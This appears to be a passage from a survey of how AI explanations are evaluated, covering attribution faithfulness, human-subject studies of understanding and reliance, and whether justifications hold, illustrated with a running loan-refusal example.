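Tests from the past year suggest that attributions still do not reliably show the direction of a feature's effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions with the effects of intervening on 116 features inside a language model. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between a feature's attributed importance and the size of its real effect was about 0.26 to 0.28, while the correlation for direction was not distinguishable from zero. In the linear version of the experiment, the weights of a simple classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. An auditor could use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to examine first, but not to predict whether turning a feature up would raise or lower the output.

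*CID* (2025) introduces a method for tabular data based on counterfactual cases and tests it against SHAP, LIME and another counterfactual method on diabetes and heart disease data. The new method had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores overall, though LIME was also competitive. These scores depend on how a test removes features, and the comparison covered only two datasets, so the result is modest evidence that the method would be more faithful elsewhere.

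### Matching the test to the claim

Researchers still rely heavily on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models with some of their layers removed, chose these two because an earlier comparison of six measures found that they gave better scores to more faithful explanations and took little computation. This is a reason to prefer them to poor measures, but they can still contradict each other.

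Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They analyse eight tests and argue that most of the conflict comes from what each test takes the explanation to claim. "Your missed payment" could mean three things:

- The refusal depended on the missed payment. Removing it tests this, and the claim is true.
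- The missed payment was enough for a refusal. Keeping it alone tests this, and the claim is false for the first reference applicant.
- The missed payment cost her a certain number of points. Comparing that number with the actual change in the score tests this, and the claim is true if the letter says four.

On this view, we can't judge whether the letter is faithful until someone specifies what it means, and what it should mean depends on its purpose. This seems right for lists of features, which convey very little by themselves. Faithfulness is still not a matter of taste, because once the meaning is specified, whether the letter is true depends on the model. For example, the letter about debts is false on all three readings.

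Shanklin and colleagues apply the idea to American credit refusals. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among the possible reasons as SHAP does, and reports the reasons with the largest shares. For the loan applicant and the first reference profile, it would assign 4 points to the missed payment and 2 to the district. The notice would list the missed payment first, and would include the district only if it had room for a second reason.

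The official commentary on the American rule says that "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". It does not require any single method for choosing the reasons. One of its two examples compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the other with everyone who applied. Calculating that the district accounts for 2 points out of 6 does not settle whether it is a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues look to the purposes of the notices, which include helping applicants improve their chances and discouraging lenders from discriminating. A notice that mentioned only the missed payment would partly serve the first purpose, but it would hide the part of the formula most relevant to discouraging discrimination.

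## Testing whether people understand and decide better

Suppose the bank printed its whole formula on the back of the refusal letter. The explanation would be completely faithful, but an applicant who could not follow it would still not know why the bank had refused her. To find out whether an explanation helps anyone, researchers have to test people, and some of their measures prove much more than others. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

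| Measure | What the bank would ask |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Are you happy with this letter? |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand the way our model decides? |
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this other applicant? |
| Counterfactual simulation | What would have changed the model's answer? |
| Quality of decisions | Should we lend to this person? |

People can report high satisfaction and a strong sense of understanding while knowing nothing about the model. Researchers can check answers to the simulation questions by running the model. They check decisions against later outcomes or an agreed standard, so someone who predicts the model perfectly may still decide badly.

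### The feeling of understanding

Misleading explanations can lead people to trust a model more than truthful ones do. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people a biased model with either truthful explanations that revealed the bias or misleading ones. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants trusted the model almost ten times more with the misleading explanations.

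Asking people how well they understand something is not much better. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday objects. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote out the mechanism as a chain of causes, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanism than before.

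Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may use zippers all their lives without ever having to explain what the slider does to the teeth.

The fall in people's ratings of their own understanding does not show exactly what they failed to understand, either. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. After trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, participants also gave lower ratings for things they had not tried to explain, such as how snow forms. People tend to lower their ratings the second time they answer a question, even without explaining anything, so two of the experiments included a group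 that explained nothing. Ratings therefore depend partly on how humble a person feels, and researchers who want to know what someone understands need questions with right answers.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a loan model. These readers might have it because someone who knows which facts a model uses, and how those facts affected a few cases, may feel able to say how it will treat everyone. The model, a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on each case, predicted the risk of default from seven facts about the borrower. Participants played private lenders on a website and saw a table of 16 loan requests. Entries were red if they had raised the predicted risk and blue if they had lowered it, according to the attribution method SHAP.

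The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding five times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In six of the questions, participants chose which of five bands the predicted risk would fall in. In the other two, they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would get about 1.9 questions right (6 × ⅕ + 2 × ⅓), and participants averaged 2.66. Their confidence did not fall after they took the test, only after they saw the answers. A researcher who had stopped after the second rating could have reported that the explanations improved understanding.

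The experiment provides good evidence of an illusion but little evidence of whether SHAP helps. All the participants had seen the explanations before the test, so nobody knows how many questions they would have got right without them. The early rise in ratings may also have come from spending more time with the model.

### Predicting the model

Forward simulation is easy to try on the bank's formula. A new applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed no payments, has just started her job and lives in District D. She scores 9 − 0 + 0 − 2 = 7, one point short, so the bank refuses her. Someone who had read the first applicant's letter, which gave a missed payment as the only reason for refusal, would see her clean payment record and predict approval.

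One wrong prediction could be bad luck, so a test needs several cases. All four of these applicants earn 30,000 euros:

| Applicant | Score | Model's decision | Prediction from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, one year in job, District D | 5 | refuse | refuse |
| One missed payment, two years in job, elsewhere | 9 | approve | refuse |
| No missed payments, new job, District D | 7 | refuse | approve |
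| No missed payments, two years in job, elsewhere | 13 | approve | approve |

Someone who reads the letter predicts two of the four cases correctly, the average for random guessing, while someone with the formula predicts all four. If the researchers had tested only the applicants who score 5 and 13, the letter would have looked perfect. The useful test cases are those where someone with a partial or mistaken idea of the model would make a different prediction from someone who understands it.

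Counterfactual simulation can expose mistakes that forward simulation misses. Suppose another reader knows the rest of the formula but thinks that living in District D lowers the score by five points instead of two. He gives the new applicant 9 − 5 = 4 and correctly predicts a refusal. If we then ask whether one more year in her job would have been enough, he says no, because he gets 6. In fact she would have scored 9 and got the loan. He knew that the address lowered the score but not by how much, and an applicant needs to know the amount when deciding whether to wait a year or move house.

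### Better predictions, but not better decisions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also know when to follow it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, much like the bank's formula. The model used two features, bathrooms and floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some participants also saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between the groups.

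In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. Except for a group that had no model, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally estimated the price themselves. The researchers calculated two distances for each apartment:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess at that prediction|

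deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, even though following it would have helped them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares such studies and gives the average error as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

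Seeing the weights also made it harder for people to correct a large mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that inflated price than people who could not. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, whose true price was known. People who had no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than either group.

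The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices typical of the United States, and got much the same results. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People corrected the model more when they saw the message, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

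So the problem seems to be what people pay attention to, which a designer can change. A loan officer who can see the bank's formula might check the arithmetic but miss that the applicant is a self-employed baker, whom the formula was never meant to score. A warning about unusual applicants might help more than another explanation of the weights. The experiments also give a good reason to make models readable. The researchers could design the misleading apartment only because they could see the weight on bathrooms, so the display helped them find a fault even though it distracted people who were using the model.

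### When the simplified task misleads

People have to pay attention to the model to answer a forward simulation task, but in real work they can ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving similar explanations to people doing two different tasks. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, with help from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients and was right 75% of the time. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

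In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | similar meals (58%) | ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | similar meals (62%) | ingredients (63%) |
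| Correct when the AI made an error: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made an error: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People preferred different explanations in different tasks. In the real task, they preferred the lists of ingredients, although they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. Forward simulation did not show that difference. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

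Buçinca and colleagues think effort is the reason. People who had to predict the AI found the ingredient lists more demanding. People who only had to judge the meal could skip the lists and accept the AI's answer, perhaps assuming that an AI with such detailed reasons must be competent. This account fits a follow-up in which 11 people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the simplified task had. Thinking aloud is a standard way to study software, but it may make people examine explanations they would otherwise ignore.

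Researchers therefore cannot assume that results from forward simulation will carry over to decision-making. A bank that wants its officers to make better decisions, for example, has to observe them making decisions. This was only one task with an artificial AI, however, so it doesn't show that forward simulation always misleads.

### Doing better than either alone

People who judged meals without the AI were right 46% of the time. With its recommendations they were right 68% of the time, and with explanations as well, 74%. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so if accuracy were all that mattered, it would have been best to let the AI decide without them.

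Bansal and colleagues noticed the same pattern in earlier research, where the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people helped by an AI that gave explanations 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including a bad explanation. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance.

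They recruited 1,626 people online and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence (its estimate of the chance that it was right). Other groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an answer. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%. The AI was right on only 84%, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

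On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

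The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, though not on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by also explaining the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the answers the AI was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Perhaps they could see that something was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer.

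Better-written explanations did not help either. On the logic questions, people who saw a human expert's explanations under this scheme were about as accurate as those who saw only the AI's confidence, though more of them found the AI's help useful (63% compared with 45%).

### Measuring reliance

Explanations can change people's behaviour without changing how often they are right. In an invented example, loan officers look at 100 past loans and say whether each customer repaid. They can see a model's answers, which are right for 80 loans and wrong for 20.

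| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Times the officers agreed with the model | 82 | 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

With explanations, the officers accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, so they agree with the model eight more times but are correct as often as before. If we measured only agreement, the explanations would look successful, particularly to someone who wanted them to increase trust. Of the 34 users of explanation methods whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 20 gave increasing trust as one of their goals.

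Researchers therefore need two rates as well as the total. Acceptance of right answers rises from 72/80, or 90%, to 76/80, or 95%. Acceptance of wrong answers, or over-reliance, rises from 10/20, or 50%, to 14/20, or 70%. From these rates we can work out what would happen with a better or worse model:

share correct = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

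where p is the share of cases the model gets right. If the model were right 95% of the time, the officers would be correct in 88% of cases without explanations and almost 92% with them. If it were right only 60% of the time, explanations would lower the figure from 74% to 69%. This assumes that the officers' rates stay the same, which is doubtful, because people who see a model fail often usually learn to trust it less. Still, the same explanation could be worth having in one bank and harmful in another.

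The formula applies only to yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. In a test with four options, someone can reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

Agreement has a further weakness, because an officer may agree with the model without having relied on it at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues allowed for this in their third experiment by asking for an estimate before and after people saw the model's prediction, and calculating

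weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose the model predicts $1,100,000. One person first guesses $900,000 and then moves halfway to the prediction, to $1,000,000, which gives a weight of ½. Another guesses $1,000,000 and does not move, which gives a weight of 0. Both finish $100,000 from the model's prediction, but only the first person changed their guess in response to it. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model as to the eight-feature black box, and labeling the black box's predictions "Model" or "Human Expert" made no significant difference.

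In yes-or-no tasks, researchers can count how often people change their answer after seeing the model's. But asking people to answer before they see the model's answer may change how they work. It may have helped participants in the third experiment notice the odd apartments, so a bank that tests its officers this way should also have them answer first in their regular work.

### Recent evidence

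Because single experiments differ so much in their tasks and explanations, the best general evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 4,589 participants. On average, people did better with an AI that explained its answers than with no help. Explanations added little beyond the AI's answers alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

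*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, found that people improved more over what they could do alone when the AI gave an explanation. This seems more favourable to explanations, but it compares different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways, such as the task. Haag's comparison with an unexplained AI is more relevant to a bank deciding whether to pay for explanations.

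In *AutoAnalysis*, the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the people or the AI did better alone. In experiments that measured this, people with AI clearly outperformed people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger. Results were also better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. These benefits come from the choice of task and AI, and an explanation cannot make up for an AI that performs worse than its user.

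In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fluent explanations from a language model gave people no obvious advantage over seeing only an AI's prediction. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral explanation or one of two that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both kinds of persuasive ones, which fits Herman's warning about persuasive explanations. Counting the people who beat the AI is a rough measure, since someone who beats it by one case counts the same as someone who beats it by ten.

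Easy access to such prose may also strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source. It predicts that these illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. Researchers could test this with the method Chromik and colleagues used, asking people to rate their understanding and then to predict the model's output.

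### What a sound study needs

To test whether explanations help its loan officers decide better, the bank should have **a control group that uses the model without explanations**, as well as one that works alone. In the study of meals, people with explanations were right 28 percentage points more often than people without the AI, but only 6 points more often than people who saw its recommendations without explanations. The 6-point difference is also less certain, because only 19 people were in the group without explanations. The control group should also get any other information the model can easily provide. Bansal and colleagues' control group saw a confidence figure, and the bank's should see the score itself, which shows how close an applicant came to 8.

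**The cases must include enough of the model's errors.** Nobody can over-rely on a model that is always right. If the bank's model is right 95% of the time, an officer who reviews 20 files will see only one error on average. The researchers can add more errors and use the formula for the share correct to estimate results at the usual error rate, but the added errors may make the officers suspicious. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their misleading apartments at the end of the experiment for that reason.

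Even the good experiments included few errors. There were eight among the 50 beer reviews and six among the 24 meals, and the findings about mistakes in apartment prices rest on a handful of unusual apartments. Because everyone in each experiment saw the same or nearly the same cases, recruiting more people could not show whether the result would hold for other kinds of error. It might not, since explanations seemed to help people catch mistakes in the experiment with book reviews. The bank should therefore include several kinds of error, such as a wrongly recorded payment, an applicant the model was not built for, and a good applicant whom it marks down for her address.

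**The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation**, in their motives as well as their knowledge. *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants. Attention may be part of the reason. Chromik and colleagues also ran their loan study with 40 people under supervision, who spent almost ten minutes exploring the explanations, compared with less than four for the online group. The supervised group still got only 2.85 of the eight questions right on average. Members of the public were a sensible choice for estimating apartment prices, since many will buy or rent an apartment, but the bank would learn less from testing them about officers who read loan files every day and answer for their mistakes.

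**Researchers should fix the outcomes in advance**, ideally by publishing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this, and their first two experiments show why it is useful. An unplanned analysis in the first experiment found that people were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but this difference was not significant in the second. The first experiment also found, surprisingly, that people who saw the model's weights corrected a large mistake less. The team recorded this as a prediction for the second experiment and found it again.

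Without such a commitment, the researchers in the invented example could choose between very different conclusions. They could truthfully report that agreement with the model rose by eight cases, that officers accepted more of its right answers, that over-reliance rose from 50% to 70%, or that accuracy did not change.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which concerns parole decisions, warns that evaluating human-AI teams by accuracy alone risks encouraging unfair decisions. The bank's officers might be correct 82 times out of 100 with and without explanations, but make more of their mistakes on applicants from District D. The bank would notice only if it had planned to count mistakes separately for applicants inside and outside the district.

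## Judging whether a justification holds

The bank told the applicant that it had refused her "in line with our responsible lending policy". The bank was claiming that the refusal was right, and no test of faithfulness or understanding can show whether it was. The letter could describe the model accurately, and its readers could predict the model perfectly, even if the decision was bad.

### Four questions

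An evaluator can put these questions to a justification:

1. Are its reasons true?
2. Do they support the decision under an accepted standard?
3. Did they play a part in the decision?
4. Can the person affected contest them?

The applicant's missed payment and her address come out differently:

| Question | Missed payment | Living in District D |
|---|---|---|
| True? | yes, if the bank's record is right | yes |
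| Supports a refusal? | yes | depends on the standard |
| Played a part? | yes, 4 points | yes, 2 points |
| Can she contest it? | yes | not while the letter leaves it out |

Each reason has two parts that could be false. One is a fact about the applicant, such as the missed payment, which a clerk may have recorded wrongly. The other is a general claim that connects the fact to repayment, which the bank can check against past loans. Suppose 5% of the bank's borrowers default, and 20% of the defaulters live in District D, compared with 10% of those who repay. Then about 9.5% of borrowers in the district default, compared with about 4.5% elsewhere. The claim that people in District D are less likely to repay is therefore true, although more than nine in ten of them repay.

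The deduction for the district is therefore reasonable if the bank's only aim is to predict repayment, but wrong if the bank must not penalise people for facts unrelated to their own conduct or means. The missed payment counts against her under either standard.

The bank should name its standard before anyone judges the decision, because otherwise it could pick whichever one suits the result. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak. After finding that it has treated far more White patients than Black patients, the hospital switches to treating the poorest first. The final totals may look balanced, but patients could still object that the hospital changed its rule halfway. At the very least, it should tell them about the change and give its reasons. An accepted standard can also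 be wrong. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

The bank can answer the third question by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the decision changes. Changing her debts does not change it. If the bank still offers them as its justification, it appeals to a rule it does not follow, because another applicant with the same debts and figures but no missed payment would score 11 and get the loan. A good reason that played no part in the decision can show that the outcome was acceptable, but not that the bank treats its customers by an acceptable rule.

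To contest a reason, the applicant has to know what it is and reach someone who can change the decision. If she can prove that she paid on time, her score rises to 11. She can't deny that she lives in District D, but if the bank told her that her address counted, she could argue that it should not.

The missed payment passes all four tests, but the refusal may still be unjustified. Without the deduction for her district, she would have scored 9, so the missed payment alone was not enough to refuse her. If the standard rules out using her address, the bank should have approved the loan, and citing the missed payment does not justify the refusal.

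### Why acceptance is a poor test

Asking people whether they accept a justification is a quicker test, but their acceptance is weak evidence that it holds, because justifications are good at persuading people. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps that led to a conclusion, a justification gives the rationale for a step, and a strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

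Ye and Johnson based their comparison on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Its main parts fit the loan refusal like this:

| Part of the argument | In the loan refusal |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bank should refuse this application. |
| Data | She missed a payment in the past year. |
| Warrant, the rule that leads from data to claim | People who miss one payment are more likely to miss others. |
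| Backing, the support for the warrant | The bank's records of past loans. |
| Rebuttal, a condition that would defeat the claim | The bank lost her payment. |

A trace gives the data and the claim, while a justification adds the warrant and perhaps its backing. That may be why justifications were more persuasive. An auditor who accepts that the data are correct can still ask why they support the claim, which only the warrant explains.

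But a plausible warrant could make auditors just as confident in a wrong conclusion. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, people would also take longest to discover that a persuasive justification was wrong.

#### Evidence and missing evidence

Miller drew on a paper by Or Biran and Cotton. Biran also worked with Kathleen McKeown on software that writes justifications for people with no training in machine learning. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, they argue that these people would not understand the model no matter how clearly it was presented, so their software describes the evidence for a prediction instead of the model's workings.

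The method needs a linear model, or a linear approximation of the kind that LIME produces. For each feature, the software calculates two numbers:

effect = weight × the feature's value in this case

importance = weight × the feature's average value among training cases in the predicted class

The effect is what the feature contributed this time, and the importance is what it usually contributes to predictions of this kind. Comparing the two gives the feature a role:

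| What the feature usually does | Strong effect for the prediction | Weak effect | Strong effect against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly supports such predictions | normal evidence | missing evidence | contrarian counter-evidence |
| Has little effect | exceptional evidence | negligible | exceptional counter-evidence |
| Strongly opposes such predictions | contrarian evidence | missing counter-evidence | normal counter-evidence |

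The software leaves out negligible features and describes the rest with ready-made sentences, such as one in which a feature "exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". It may add a sentence from Wikipedia defining the feature.

Biran and McKeown believed that they were the first to include missing evidence. Such evidence could be useful to a loan officer. For example, the applicant in District D has just started her job, has missed no payments and scores 7. Missed payments usually contribute heavily to refusals, but in her case they contribute nothing. If the software pointed this out, the officer might look at the file again.

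The method can also hide a decisive factor. Suppose the people the bank refuses have missed 1.5 payments on average, and 10% of them live in District D. On average, missed payments then contribute 1.5 × 4 = 6 points towards a refusal, and the district contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Biran and McKeown treat features as important if they belong to the smallest set that makes up more than 75% of the total. Here, that set contains only missed payments. The cut-off for a strong effect is halfway between the weakest feature in the set and the strongest one outside it, which is (6 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 3.1 points.

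The original applicant's missed payment lowered her score by 4 points, so it counts as normal evidence. Her district lowered it by only 2, so the software would classify it as negligible and leave it out, although the bank would have approved her without that deduction. Because importance is an average, the method can omit a factor that affects few people but decides the outcome for some of them.

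#### The stock experiment

Biran and McKeown tested the software on predictions about the American stock market. A logistic regression with 23 features predicted whether the stock of each of 487 large companies would rise or fall over ten business days, from 7 to 21 July 2016. They recruited 33 people online who had no special experience in investing or machine learning. For each stock, participants saw the prediction alone, with a chart of the main features' effects, with the written justification, or with both. They then chose whether to buy or avoid the stock. The two people who made the most virtual money would get a bonus. Participants answered 1,948 questions in total, four for each stock.

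| What people saw | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Return | Agreed with the model | Said the information helped | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 23.85% | 56.57% | 15.51% | 1.71% | 85.22% | 45.79% | 2.54 |
| Chart | 28.67% | 63.16% | 23.27% | 2.10% | 81.93% | 78.44% | 3.17 |
| Text | 29.10% | 64.57% | 22.71% | 2.79% | 83.98% | 75.36% | 3.21 |
| Text and chart | 32.17% | 68.09% | 26.59% | 2.42% | 81.31% | 84.39% | 3.38 |

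Every kind of justification significantly improved people's accuracy and satisfaction compared with the prediction alone. People were also significantly more accurate with text and chart together than with the chart alone. Biran and McKeown concluded that their approach helps people decide correctly whether a prediction is accurate.

Even the best accuracy, 32.17%, is well below the 50% that tossing a coin would achieve on average. The other figures help to explain why. Accuracy is the share of choices that were right, either buying a stock that rose or avoiding one that fell. Precision is the share of the bought stocks that rose, and recall is the share of the rising stocks that people bought. Let *s* be the share of all stocks that rose. People made mistakes by avoiding stocks that rose and by buying stocks that fell, so

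1 − accuracy = s × (1 − recall) + s × (recall ÷ precision − recall)

and therefore

s = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

For people who saw only the prediction, this gives 0.7615 ÷ 0.9640, or about 0.79. The other three rows give the same answer. About 79% of the stocks rose, so someone who bought every stock without reading anything would have been right more than twice as often as the best group.

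Participants also did worse than chance at choosing stocks to buy. Randomly picked stocks would have risen 79% of the time, compared with 57% for stocks people bought after seeing only the prediction and 68% for those they bought with text and chart.

Much of the improvement in accuracy could have come from buying more stocks. The figures imply that people bought about 22% of the stocks when they saw only the prediction and 31% when they had the text and chart. In a market where 79% of stocks rose, that increase would have raised the accuracy of random choices from about 34% to 39%, or about five of the eight percentage points that people gained.

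Biran and McKeown interpreted the drop in agreement as a sign that the justifications gave people enough information to overrule the model. But the agreement figures are inconsistent with the other results. The model predicted slightly more rises than falls, according to the paper. If so, people who bought only 22% of the stocks must have disagreed with it in at least 28% of cases, and could not have agreed with it 85% of the time.

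The experiment is therefore weak evidence that justifications help people tell good predictions from bad ones. People did make fewer bad choices with text and chart, and some of that improvement may reflect better judgement. But almost anything that made cautious people more willing to buy would have raised their accuracy in those two weeks. Repeating the experiment when most stocks are falling would separate the two effects.

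People's acceptance of a justification can be misleading. When given both text and a chart, people said the information had helped them in 84% of cases, although they did worse than chance at choosing stocks. Biran and McKeown also describe a study of film recommendations in which people preferred simple, conclusive justifications, such as the presence of a favourite actor. They were less satisfied with justifications that mentioned the model's confidence than with no justification. A designer who aimed for satisfaction might therefore remove information about how uncertain a prediction was.

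### Can reliability replace interpretability?

Only the third of the four questions concerns how the system reached its decision. Some philosophers would drop that question, at least for systems that have proved reliable.

Krishnan argued that researchers could pursue the goals of interpretability, including justification, without mentioning interpretability. Reliabilism, a well-known view in philosophy, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone understands the process. For example, people rely on their memories without knowing how the brain stores them. Likewise, a long record of correct outputs could justify trusting a model's next output. If the worry is discrimination, researchers can look for it in the training data and the outputs.

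Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man donates blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. This is his motivating reason, but it is a poor normative reason because his doctor could test him without putting other patients at risk.

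They argue that methods such as LIME are supposed to reveal a model's motivating reasons but do not, because many different simple models would fit the same outputs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports that Babic, at a 2022 panel, compared this to a court clerk explaining that a judge refused parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt.

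Babic and colleagues would prefer people to give normative reasons for a system's decisions. If a patient asks why he is low on the kidney waiting list, the hospital should compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely survival with those of other patients. It should also be able to say that his race did not count. Babic and colleagues think people have to do this reasoning themselves, because data about what most people prefer cannot settle what is right. In their view, people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it. They still favour simple models where those work, but doubt that simple models can replace the largest systems.

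They support this with two comparisons. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials and regulators have shown that it is safe and effective, even though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Similarly, an appeal court reviewing a trial judge's decision assesses the reasons the judge gave and does not investigate what actually motivated her.

#### The causes may be what is wrong

The obvious reply is that the unexamined part of a decision may be the objectionable part, and some of Babic and colleagues' own examples support this. To show that understanding does not guarantee trust, they imagine a fair and transparent system for allocating organs that also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would stop trusting the system. But they could learn it only by understanding how the system works, and a hospital that looked only for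 good normative reasons could defend most of the system's decisions without noticing the penalty.

In another example, 50 older White patients in poor health fill the first 50 places in a queue for organs, ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients. Babic and colleagues find this very hard to justify, but add that someone could perhaps defend the same queue if coin tosses had produced it. If so, whether the queue is acceptable depends on what caused it. They admit that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, so the real cause is sometimes relevant even there.

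The comparison with paracetamol fails for a different reason. Patients want pain relief, which trials measure, and the way the drug works chemically wrongs nobody. The grounds of a loan decision may wrong an applicant even if the bank's predictions are accurate on average. The bank's record of reliability also covers only the applicants it accepted.

Checking the overall pattern of decisions may not expose a bad ground either. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from District D and 540 of 900 from elsewhere. Both groups have a 60% approval rate, but 70 of the District D applicants would have passed without the two-point deduction, so the bank refused ten people only because of their address.

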